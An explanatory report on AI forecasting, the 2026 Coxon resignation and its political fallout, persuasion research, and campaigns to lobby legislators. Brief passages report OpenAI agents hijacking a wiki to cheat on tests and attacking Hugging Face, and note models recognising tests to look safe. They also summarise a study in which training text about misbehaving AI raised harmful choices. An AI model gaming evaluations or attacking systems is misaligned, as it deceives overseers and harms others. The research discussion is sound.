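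The exact ranking hardly matters for most amateurs, because they are not among the ten best human forecasters either. The co-founder of Preseen, another forecasting company, told Hürriyet Daily News (*Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*) that he expects AI to dominate the real-money markets soon. He sells such a system, so he may be biased, but if he is right, ordinary traders will find few wrong prices left to correct.

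Human forecasters may be able to add more on conditional forecasts, which let a legislator compare the risk with and without a law. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier, FRI had found AI significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to expected AI to get better at them gradually. They wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person, but thought it was still worse than top superforecasters.

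### When a better forecast is worth something

A more accurate forecast helps only if it changes somebody's decision. The value of information is how much better, in expectation, someone's decision is than the one they would have made without it.

Suppose a health agency can spend $1.1 million to protect its hospitals against an AI-run cyberattack. The protection would prevent $2 million of damage if the attack came and would be wasted if it didn't, so the agency should buy it only if the attack is more than 55% likely. The price on a prediction market implies a 57% chance. A careful forecaster then moves the price to 53%, which is the best estimate anyone could make.

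- At 57% the agency buys the protection, and on average it loses $1.1 million − 0.53 × $2 million = $40,000.
- At 53% it doesn't buy the protection, and avoids that loss.

The correction is worth $40,000. It would be worth nothing if the protection cost $1 million, because the threshold would be 50% and the agency would buy at either market price. It would also be worth nothing if the protection cost $1.2 million, because the agency would refuse at either market price.

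A forecaster usually doesn't know the threshold. If it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, there is a 4% chance that it lies between 53% and 57%. When it does, the correction saves $40,000 on average, so its expected value is 0.04 × $40,000 = $1,600. Correcting a 40-point error has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold and saves $400,000 on average when it does, so its expected value is $160,000. A correction ten times as large is therefore worth a hundred times as much, which is a strong reason to look for badly wrong forecasts on neglected questions rather than make small corrections to popular ones.

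New facts can be worth even more. If someone found out for certain whether the attack was coming, the agency would buy the $1.1 million protection only when it needed it, and would gain $900,000 in 53% of cases, or $477,000 on average. But none of this has any value if the agency never looks at the market or hears from the person with the facts.

### The dispute over funding

*Forecasting is Way Overrated* argues that decision-makers have had plenty of time to use forecasts and have gained little from them. It is by a former forecaster who ranked first on Manifold for about a year and made tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket. He says he would gain status if forecasting proved useful, but he wants effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good, to stop funding forecasting.

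He estimates that the movement has spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, along with thousands of years of people's working and spare time. For comparison, he points to about 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity, hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, and AI laws that have passed or nearly passed. He knows of hardly any case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision about something that mattered. He thinks forecasting survives because it is a game that feels like work, and gives the example of correcting a market on AI from 57% to 53%.

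The chief executive of FRI wrote a long reply. It agrees with many of the criticisms and says forecasting's impact has been far from what its author had hoped, but claims that FRI's work has already affected important decisions. An outsider can check only some of the evidence:

| Claim by FRI's chief executive | What is public |
|---|---|
| FRI informed AI companies' policies on what safeguards they need as their models become more capable | No details of any decision that changed |
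| FRI advised senior American national security officials | No details |
| FRI did research for grant decisions at Coefficient Giving | No account of which grants changed |
| An FRI tournament helped persuade Coefficient Giving to fund better tests of AI | The funder's announcement cites the tournament, but FRI says it learned privately that the tournament had played a role |
| Major reports and newspapers cite FRI | Anyone can look up the citations, which include the International AI Safety Report and the *New York Times* |

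The AI tests are the best of these examples. Forecasters in the tournament expected AI to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years, and found that those scores would do little to settle their disagreements about AI's effects. That gave a funder a reason to pay for different tests, though we don't know whether the funder would have paid for them anyway. The citations show that people read FRI's work, but not that anyone acted differently because of it.

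The secret examples may be real, since companies and security agencies often demand confidentiality. But a donor can't tell a confidential success from a meeting that changed nothing. The chief executive's examples concern professional research, often done directly for the people who would use it, and none involves an unpaid user of a forecasting site changing a decision.

Others who replied questioned the criticism. The Swift Centre, a British forecasting consultancy, said it had never received the millions the post attributed to it, and the writer promised to correct this. An employee of Founders Pledge, which makes grants for donors, thought the post gave forecasting too little time to prove itself. The employee, a superforecaster, also knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a forecast of 63% than to one of 65%. They thought the main benefit came from producing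 a forecast, which makes people break a problem into parts and state exactly where they disagree.

Coefficient Giving has closed its Forecasting Fund, which made $15.9 million in grants in 2025. It can still support forecasting through its other funds, but those grants will probably have to compete with other ways of reaching the same goal.

### How experts have done on AI progress

Decisions about AI depend on accurate forecasts of AI, which good forecasters have been unusually bad at making. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In late 2025 it asked what the best model would score in 2026 on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according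 to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had together already solved three. But FRI had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

It happened again in spring 2026, when the panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a skilled person would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey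 closed.

Experts have come to expect faster progress, but not much faster. Respondents to the same survey gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happens. The definition of AGI was demanding, since the AI had to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

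The median forecast in a series of surveys of AI researchers has also moved earlier, from 2061 in a 2018 paper to 2047 in the 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says it is unclear whether the researchers learned from events or kept to an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away.

Alexander describes two explanations for the underestimates. One is that forecasters made a single mistake about the overall pace of AI progress. Because all of AI's abilities improve together, that mistake would make dozens of their answers wrong at once, and they might do fine later. The other is that the usual forecasting method fails for AI. Good forecasters start from how often similar things happened in the past and adjust slightly, but simple theories about the effect of more computing power may have worked better.

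On either explanation, the forecasters' errors are highly correlated, so adding another person who thinks the same way barely improves the forecast. A correct argument for why they are all wrong would help a great deal, but nobody can be sure in advance which argument is correct. FRI's chief executive was disappointed by the panel's accuracy and said it would help far more to know which experts to trust, and FRI is now trying to identify them. Also, the clear underestimates concern test scores. According to the same reply, there is less evidence about whether people have misjudged AI's effects on society or its dangers.

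### Probabilities of extinction

People argue most about the probability that AI will cause human extinction, often called "p(doom)". In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore such figures. They accept that people can study the question and that forecasts may help companies. But they argue that a government must be able to justify restrictions to the people it restricts, and they think nobody can justify these numbers.

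Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI rest on personal judgement. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from many past crashes, but AI has never caused an extinction and nothing similar enough has happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid by counting small impacts and applying physics, but there is no comparable theory of how people might lose control of AI. Personal judgements of the risk vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

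A good record on other questions doesn't show whom to believe, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The second greatly exaggerates rare dangers, but the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point each time. The first forecaster would need about a trillion questions to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead under the Brier score, and about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, another common rule.

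Most estimates of AI risk may be too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty for a wrong forecast of 0%, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the higher end of their range.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what raises it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies would also be good enough if the risk were high.

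Another reader thinks the number is even less useful than they say. We can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike assuming nobody tries to prevent it, then ask how much a defence would help. AI risk has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as an ordinary part of making them useful. A figure of 5% is therefore hard to use unless we know which precautions the forecaster assumed.

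Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case that another personal estimate of p(doom) adds almost nothing, but that doesn't mean officials can treat the risk as zero. No track record can settle whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%. That dispute doesn't affect the case for an easy precaution that is worth taking at 0.1%, but it matters a great deal for a burdensome ban that would be worth it only above 1%.

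Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about forecasts of test scores and economic effects, which can soon be checked against events. But those questions need careful definitions. Metaculus users once gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by graduate exam results.

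### Why officials ignore forecasts

The Swift Centre's executive director, a former British Treasury policy adviser, says that senior officials often don't know which risks they should look at. Forecasters answer precise questions that nobody in government has asked, and spend weeks on the wording. Officials would rather have help finding the right questions and don't care whether one forecaster is 2% more accurate than another.

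Even a relevant forecast may never reach a minister. In the experience of the Swift Centre's director, a minister's private office or a senior official is likely to send back a paper containing a raw percentage because it is too technical. Some of the ministers the director worked with couldn't read a graph properly. The director also complains that funders spent tens of millions on websites and research reports that few officials read. The Bank of England and the body that trains 50,000 British policy officials were once interested in workshops, but the director couldn't find the money to run them. The Swift Centre earns money from this kind of work, so the complaint is partly self-interested.

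Tetlock said on a conference panel reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026) that prominent experts have little reason to give numerical probabilities, because the best they can do is tie and they may lose status if they are wrong. Instead, they say "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%.

The Swift Centre's director thinks numbers are most useful for exposing a disagreement like that. Two officials who both call an accident "possible" may discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart, and then have to explain why. This can improve the advice a minister receives even if the minister never sees a probability. But these discussions happen inside government, so an outsider can contribute only by sending the officials an argument or fact they can use.

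At the same panel, FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, recommended starting with the questions policymakers care about, but users of forecasting sites mostly choose from questions that someone has already posted. A person who wants a forecast to matter would do better to find an official with a decision to make and ask what they need to know.

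## Jacob Coxon's resignation, and what commentary by other people can do

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X late on Tuesday 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had never posted there before that month, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI. Members of Congress were talking about the post within a day, and after two days it had more than 150 million views. His only appeal was to researchers at AI companies, whom he urged to "call for different conditions". He didn't ask legislators for a law or a company for a particular change, so the post was almost entirely commentary.

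### From the July letter to Amodei's essay

The argument about slowing down had started earlier. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the signatories. On 29 July, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

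On the weekend before Coxon resigned, Reuters revealed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year and used it to cheat on tests, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026). That Sunday, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he favoured both binding rules and voluntary steps to slow development.

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would behave well. He also wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030.

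Anthropic employees soon supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on aligning AI with human intentions, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most worried (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

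On Wednesday Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, called for a special session on AI. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that by Friday dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had asked for urgent action. Some promoted bills, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI. Republican leaders showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent, and the House had four working days left before the November elections.

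Amodei published an essay on Saturday 12 September urging AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said within hours that they agreed. House Speaker Mike Johnson responded on Sunday that emergency regulation would lose "the race to China". On Monday the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, demanded a classified briefing for all senators, and President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported that no bill was close to becoming law before members left to campaign.

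### What 150 million views means

The reported view counts rose steadily. Deadline put the count at nearly 76 million overnight, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave 115 million on Wednesday, and Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026) gave over 150 million on Thursday afternoon. These figures all come from X's counter, which nobody outside the company can audit.

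The counter also records how often X displayed the post, so a person who scrolled past it three times can count three times. The view count therefore can't show how many accounts saw the post, although Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, refers at one point to more than 100 million accounts. When the post had 140 million views, it had a little over 700,000 likes, or about one for every 200 views.

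Even so, the post reached far more people than similar warnings had.

| Resignation | Date | Reported views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million in 48 hours; over 7 million in another report |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | over 150 million in two days |

### Why this warning spread

Others had already said what Coxon said. Leike had written that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Steven Adler, another OpenAI researcher, had called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" in January 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who is much more famous than Coxon, left Google in 2023 so he could talk freely about the danger. Tech Brew (2026) reports that at least four prominent people publicly left AI companies in a single week of February 2026, though one of them was objecting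 to advertisements in ChatGPT.

Resigning can be a costly signal, an act that shows sincerity because someone insincere would not give up so much. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have become his to keep. The company was preparing a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion. Marcus had called *AI 2027* practically marketing for AI companies, but Coxon had given up his chance to profit if his warnings worked as marketing for Anthropic.

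Suppose that half of the researchers who issue such warnings believe them and half want attention. If one in ten of the believers would give up their shares, and only one in 200 of the others, then the chance that someone who does give them up is a believer is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.005) = 95%

The signal is evidence only of sincerity, and a sincere researcher can still be wrong about the risk. Coxon's signal was also weaker than it could have been, because he kept his shares in OpenAI. The sacrifice can't explain the first surge, since the post seems to have had tens of millions of views before Axios reported the sacrifice.

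Coxon's inside knowledge mattered because it let him report how his colleagues talked. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he told WIRED that people at Anthropic described the next year or two as "crunch time" for humanity. He published no documents and accused nobody of breaking a rule. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later.

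Hubinger and Marks then confirmed much of it under their own names, which made it harder to dismiss as gossip from a man who had worked there for four months. Part of this was already known. In a 2022 survey, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of it. But an anonymous survey is much easier to ignore than a senior employee who publicly agrees with someone who has just quit.

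The timing probably mattered more. Lichtenberg points out that when Hinton resigned there was no public anger about AI for his warning to draw on. Polls began to show majority opposition to data centres in February and March 2026, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and writes that by September the ground had dried out. This fits the failure of Sharma's letter, which came just as opinion was turning and five months before the attack. But the shift in opinion and the incidents both came between February and September, so we can't tell which made the difference.

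Coxon also had help. He gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive interview before he posted, and Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. Lambert suspects, without proof, that Coxon told AI safety groups in advance and asked them to share the post. Lambert regards this as normal practice and doesn't think anybody involved expected the result.

Some of it may have been luck. Lichtenberg describes "information cascades", in which people stop relying on their own judgement and copy those who went before. Suppose everyone has a private hunch about whether a warning is sound, and each hunch has a 60% chance of being right. People state their views one after another, and everyone can hear them.

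1. The first person follows their hunch, and so does the second.
2. If those two agree, the third person should agree as well, even with the opposite hunch, because two hunches outweigh one.
3. The fourth person knows that the third would have agreed in any case and learns nothing from it, so they copy too. So does everyone after them.

The first two people are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time. If they disagree, the next two are in the same position as the first two. The crowd therefore ends up unanimous and wrong in 16 / (36 + 16) = 31% of cases, so even the agreement of a million people is no stronger evidence than two hunches. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, and an equally good warning may fail to spread because the first few people who saw it dismissed it.

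### What would have happened without him

Several of that month's events should not be credited to Coxon. The July letter and Altman's remark about slowing down came weeks before Coxon's post, and Pachocki's came two days before. Amodei had already signed the letter and, by June, had published a long essay on AI policy, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. His September essay came only four days after the post, so he may have brought it forward because of the uproar, but the timing is the only evidence for that. Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development, and Senator Richard Blumenthal was separately demanding answers from OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face.

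The case that Coxon caused the burst of statements in Congress is much stronger. They came within three days, and Solender reports that his post set them off. Some came from people who rarely express worry about extinction, such as the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

If Lambert is right about the dry ground, though, the next resignation or rogue agent might have had the same effect, and Coxon would only have brought the debate forward by weeks or months. That could still matter a lot just before an election, when candidates are deciding what to promise.

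The episode may not have helped. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Lambert thinks the episode was very bad for AI. He expects it to lead people who want faster development to dismiss all safety work as mass delusion, and to leave little room for those who fear cyberattacks and engineered diseases but not extinction. He accepts that Coxon acted in good faith.

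Forlini complains that the post gave the public nothing to do. When it reached her group chat with other reporters, none of whom cover technology, one of them asked her what to do about the apocalypse. Coxon had named no bill or project to stop. In later interviews he suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, but far fewer people will have seen that. Other people on social media did tell readers to call their legislators.

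### Whether talking changes minds

Coxon started with no followers, which might encourage other people who have none, but he had spent three years inside the two companies, a national newspaper was ready to print his story, and colleagues were willing to vouch for him. Someone without these advantages can share a post like his. One more repost does almost nothing once a post has 100 million views. A repost in the first few minutes could matter, but nobody knows in advance which post will spread widely.

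80,000 Hours recommends talking to people you know, and political scientists have run experiments on something similar. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that ordinary campaigning through calls, visits and advertising has an average effect of zero on how people vote in general elections.

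"Deep canvassing" has done better. The canvasser asks about the voter's own experiences, listens without judging and tells a story in return. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) tested it in Florida, where 56 canvassers spoke to 501 voters. Some voters talked for about ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people, while a randomly chosen comparison group talked about recycling. Prejudice fell in the first group by more than Americans' prejudice against gay people had fallen, on average, between 1998 and 2012. The difference between the two groups was still there three months later.

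Their larger follow-up, *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), covered 6,869 voters in seven places. In one experiment, on immigration, canvassers who only gave arguments had no effect. Canvassers who also exchanged stories shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months. On an issue that splits people evenly, a shift of that size moves about three people in a hundred from one side to the other. At that rate, someone who had ten such conversations would probably not change anyone's mind.

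These canvassers were trained strangers talking about prejudice. A friend is more trusted and can return to the subject, but has probably never practised listening without judging. AI risk is also less personal than prejudice, and few people have a story to tell about it. Still, asking what someone thinks and saying how you came to worry may work better than reciting arguments.

Written messages about AI can also shift opinion, at least briefly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants saw news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, and no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This answers the common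 objection that talking about extinction distracts from present harms. But reading headlines in a survey is very different from seeing them among hundreds of other posts, and a change in a survey answer may not last.

80,000 Hours also wants to raise the issue's salience, but an experiment that measures only people's opinions can't show whether a conversation makes them care more about AI when they vote.

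### Friends, bots and what officials believe

80,000 Hours also claims that opinions are "surprisingly contagious" through social networks, and that officials misjudge public opinion because of what they see on social media.

One experiment offers some support for the first. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who said they had voted. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond et al., 2012) compared these users with a small group who saw no reminder, and estimated that the reminder produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 among the users' friends, mainly close ones. So an effect on one person can spread to several others. But most people already approve of voting, and it is easier to vote because a friend did than to come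 to share a friend's fear of superintelligence.

The second claim is partly true, because politicians do misjudge the public. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, surveyed thousands of American state politicians and found that those in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, even on issues such as gun control, where polls were plentiful. But the study doesn't show that social media caused the mistake.

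For that part, 80,000 Hours says only that faking opinion with bots "probably works", because people in AI, government and journalism spend so much time on X. Events in September give this some support. Luna, Sanders and other members of Congress answered Coxon on X, and Lichtenberg treated the view count as a sign of what the public would accept. But they may have reacted to Coxon and his colleagues and paid little attention to the thousands of ordinary people who replied.

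If officials judge public opinion by the posts they scroll past, sincere posts by ordinary people correct a false impression of it. These posts have to come from many different people, because a handful of very active accounts would look much like the bots. Officials can also learn what voters think from polls, which anyone can send them.

### How a warning can go wrong

When Karnofsky considers which messages about AI ordinary people should spread, he worries most that listeners will accept only half of a warning. Suppose you tell a friend that AI will soon be very powerful and that building it in a hurry is dangerous. The first point is easier to grasp, so the friend may accept it and miss the second. The friend then concludes that the right country or company should build it first, and tries to help. Karnofsky says he has seen this happen in several important cases that he doesn't feel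 free to name. He is especially concerned about national security officials, who are used to thinking about rivals.

Johnson responded to the September warnings that AI might kill everyone by saying that America must not lose the race to China. He would probably have said so without Coxon, but Coxon's thread made it easy because it described future systems that could "hack anything" and transform any field overnight, which a politician may want for his own side.

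For this reason, Karnofsky prefers messages that explain why AI could endanger whoever builds it. A system that people can't control threatens its owners as much as their enemies, so building it first doesn't protect them. He also wants more people to understand that a model can behave well in tests because it has learned to recognise them, so good results may be misleading. A third message he favours is that companies should have to show that a powerful system is safe before they release it. He is wary of simply saying that AI is dangerous, because people who don't know why may decide after a quiet year that the problem has gone away.

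Messages also get distorted as they spread. Coxon wrote about what AI developers believe, and he told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, but the headline of Forlini's article was that he "claims AI could kill us all by 2030". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake. Lambert adds that people often mean very different things by "existential risk". A reader who wants to pass on a warning can at least check the original and keep its qualifications.

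Fatalism is another danger. Someone who hears that everyone may be dead in four years, but not what can be done about it, has little reason to write to anybody. Forlini thought Coxon's post was more likely to create anxiety than change. A writer can add one concrete request to a warning in a single sentence.

Karnofsky generally advises favouring repeated conversations with people who already listen to you over trying to go viral. He wants the listener to be able to defend the idea in a detailed argument afterwards, which is a demanding standard. This advice suits a person with little influence quite well, since explaining something properly to three friends doesn't require a large audience.

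### Commentary as training data

Public writing may also affect how AI systems behave. AI companies train language models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, including stories and arguments about AI that deceives people and seizes power. A model learns from this text what AI systems are supposed to be like, and might then act that way. If so, *AI 2027* and thousands of posts by worried people could slightly increase the danger they describe.

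Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch and varied how much of the training text was about AI behaving well or badly. They described situations to each model and asked which action it would take. Adding artificial documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose harmful actions more often. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the share of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant weakened these differences but did not remove them.

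The models were far smaller than the best commercial ones, and they answered questions about imaginary situations. Those answers are easier to influence than what an agent does over hours of real work. The researchers also added many documents written for the purpose, whereas one person's writing is a tiny part of a training set. A 500-word post is roughly 700 tokens, the word fragments that models read. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, that is about one part in 14 billion.

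The companies have far more control over this than any commentator. They can leave out stories about murderous machines or, as the experiment suggests, add many more about helpful ones. A person deciding whether to publish a warning can reasonably ignore its effect on future models and think about the people who will read it.

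## Contacting legislators: the British and American campaigns

Unlike most posts about AI, a letter to a legislator is a request for a particular person to make a particular decision. Two groups organise such letters in both Britain and the United States. ControlAI is a nonprofit that wants governments to ban superintelligence. PauseAI, better known for its street protests, wants an international pause in training the most capable models.

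ControlAI's staff ask legislators for meetings, explain the risk of extinction and invite them to sign a short public statement. Its website also helps constituents email their own representatives. García Martínez, a staff member, held more than 150 meetings with British parliamentarians and their teams between September 2024 and February 2026, which she describes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The MPs and staff who first saw the statement all said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By 5 May 2026, 125 legislators had signed it. Of these, 93 sat in the UK Parliament, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

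That count comes from lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, which also separates the staff's work from the public's. Its two writers belong to a community that works with ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on their draft.

| | ControlAI's staff | Constituents |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, to May 2026 | More than 160 meetings; about half the legislators who did not already support the campaign then signed | More than 10,000 emails, which brought in an estimated 5–10 signatures |
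| United States, over about nine months | Briefings for 18 members of Congress and for staff at more than 90 offices | No published estimate of results |

According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea Miotti, 2026), more than 30,000 constituents in the two countries had sent more than 160,000 messages by January 2026, or about five each. There were only slightly more than 10,000 British emails, so most of the rest presumably went to American legislators.

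Staff therefore won most of the signatures. About three people worked on the British Parliament for 16 months, or roughly eight working days per signature. The emails produced one signature per 1,000 to 2,000 sent. If each email took ten minutes to write, volunteers spent 21 to 42 working days per signature, though they cost ControlAI almost nothing.

The emails may have helped in ways this estimate doesn't count. García Martínez says support began to spread by itself after 40 or 50 legislators had signed, partly because more constituents were writing in. But by then supporters were also introducing her to their colleagues, and AI was in the news more often, so nobody can say how much the emails contributed. The success rate of the meetings is also a poor guide to how the rest of Parliament would respond, because legislators who agree to meet are probably more interested than those who refuse.

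Signing the statement commits legislators to rather little. They agree that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and they ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems, but they don't ask for a ban.

PauseAI relies more on volunteers and publishes advice and templates for people who want to write to or meet their representatives. Its best-known result in Parliament is an open letter from August 2025, in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise about safety testing. TIME reported it in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. The letter put pressure on Google but did not propose a law.

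### What happens to a letter, a call or a visit

An American congressional office first checks the writer's address, because it has little interest in people the member doesn't represent. A junior employee then records the subject and the writer's position in a database. Everyone who takes the same position usually gets the same reply, which a more senior aide has approved. The member sees a regular summary of the totals and perhaps a few letters that staff picked out. A copied template can add to the totals but has almost no chance of being one of those letters.

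Calls usually go to an intern or a junior assistant, who writes down the caller's name, town and request. The office then counts the call in the same totals. A visitor normally meets the aide who handles the subject, or someone at the member's local office. The aide can ask questions and may write a note for the member, and the visitor learns whom to contact next time.

British MPs have smaller teams, often of two to five people, who spend much of their time on constituents' personal problems. By convention, MPs deal only with their own constituents. An MP can forward a constituent's letter about policy to the responsible minister and ask for a reply, so civil servants may have to consider it too. Most MPs also hold surgeries, which are regular sessions where constituents can talk to them in person. Members of the Lords have no constituents, so the emails to MPs explain little of the support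 there.

80,000 Hours recommends giving your address, explaining in your own words what worries you, making one specific request and asking for a reply. It also suggests writing again roughly every six months. This advice fits the way offices sort their mail. The specific request matters because legislators often don't know what they could do about AI. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"

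### What congressional staff say

80,000 Hours also says that over 90% of congressional staff think a visit or a personal email would help sway an undecided member. The claim matches surveys by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices. According to its report *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017), 99% of staff in 2004, 97% in 2010 and 94% in 2015 said that visits from constituents would have "some" or "a lot of" influence on an undecided member. In 2015, 92% said the same of personal emails.

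Most staff who thought emails had influence said they had some rather than a lot. In the 2010 survey, nearly half of staff expected a visit to have a lot of influence, but only about a fifth expected that of a personal email. Around four-fifths said visits from lobbyists had at least some influence, and about half said the same of identical form emails. Because staff said that almost everything had some influence, we can't learn much from their answers about the effect of any one letter.

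Staff also have a reason to give the flattering answer, since their employer's job is to represent constituents. Even an honest aide can't observe how the member would have voted without the letter. The question covered only undecided members and didn't measure how many there are. On a bill that divides the parties, there may be very few.

### What experiments have found

Researchers can measure the effect of contacting legislators more reliably by choosing at random which ones the public will contact, then comparing their votes with everyone else's. Daniel Bergan did this in New Hampshire, where health campaigners' supporters emailed a randomly chosen group of state legislators in favor of a bill to ban smoking in workplaces. In *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Bergan estimated that the emails raised support for the bill by roughly 20 percentage points.

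Bergan and Richard Cole then tested phone calls in Michigan, where constituents called randomly chosen state legislators and asked them to vote for a bill against bullying in schools. *Call Your Legislator* (2015) reports that the calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. Michigan has only 148 state legislators, so chance could have made the estimate much too high or too low.

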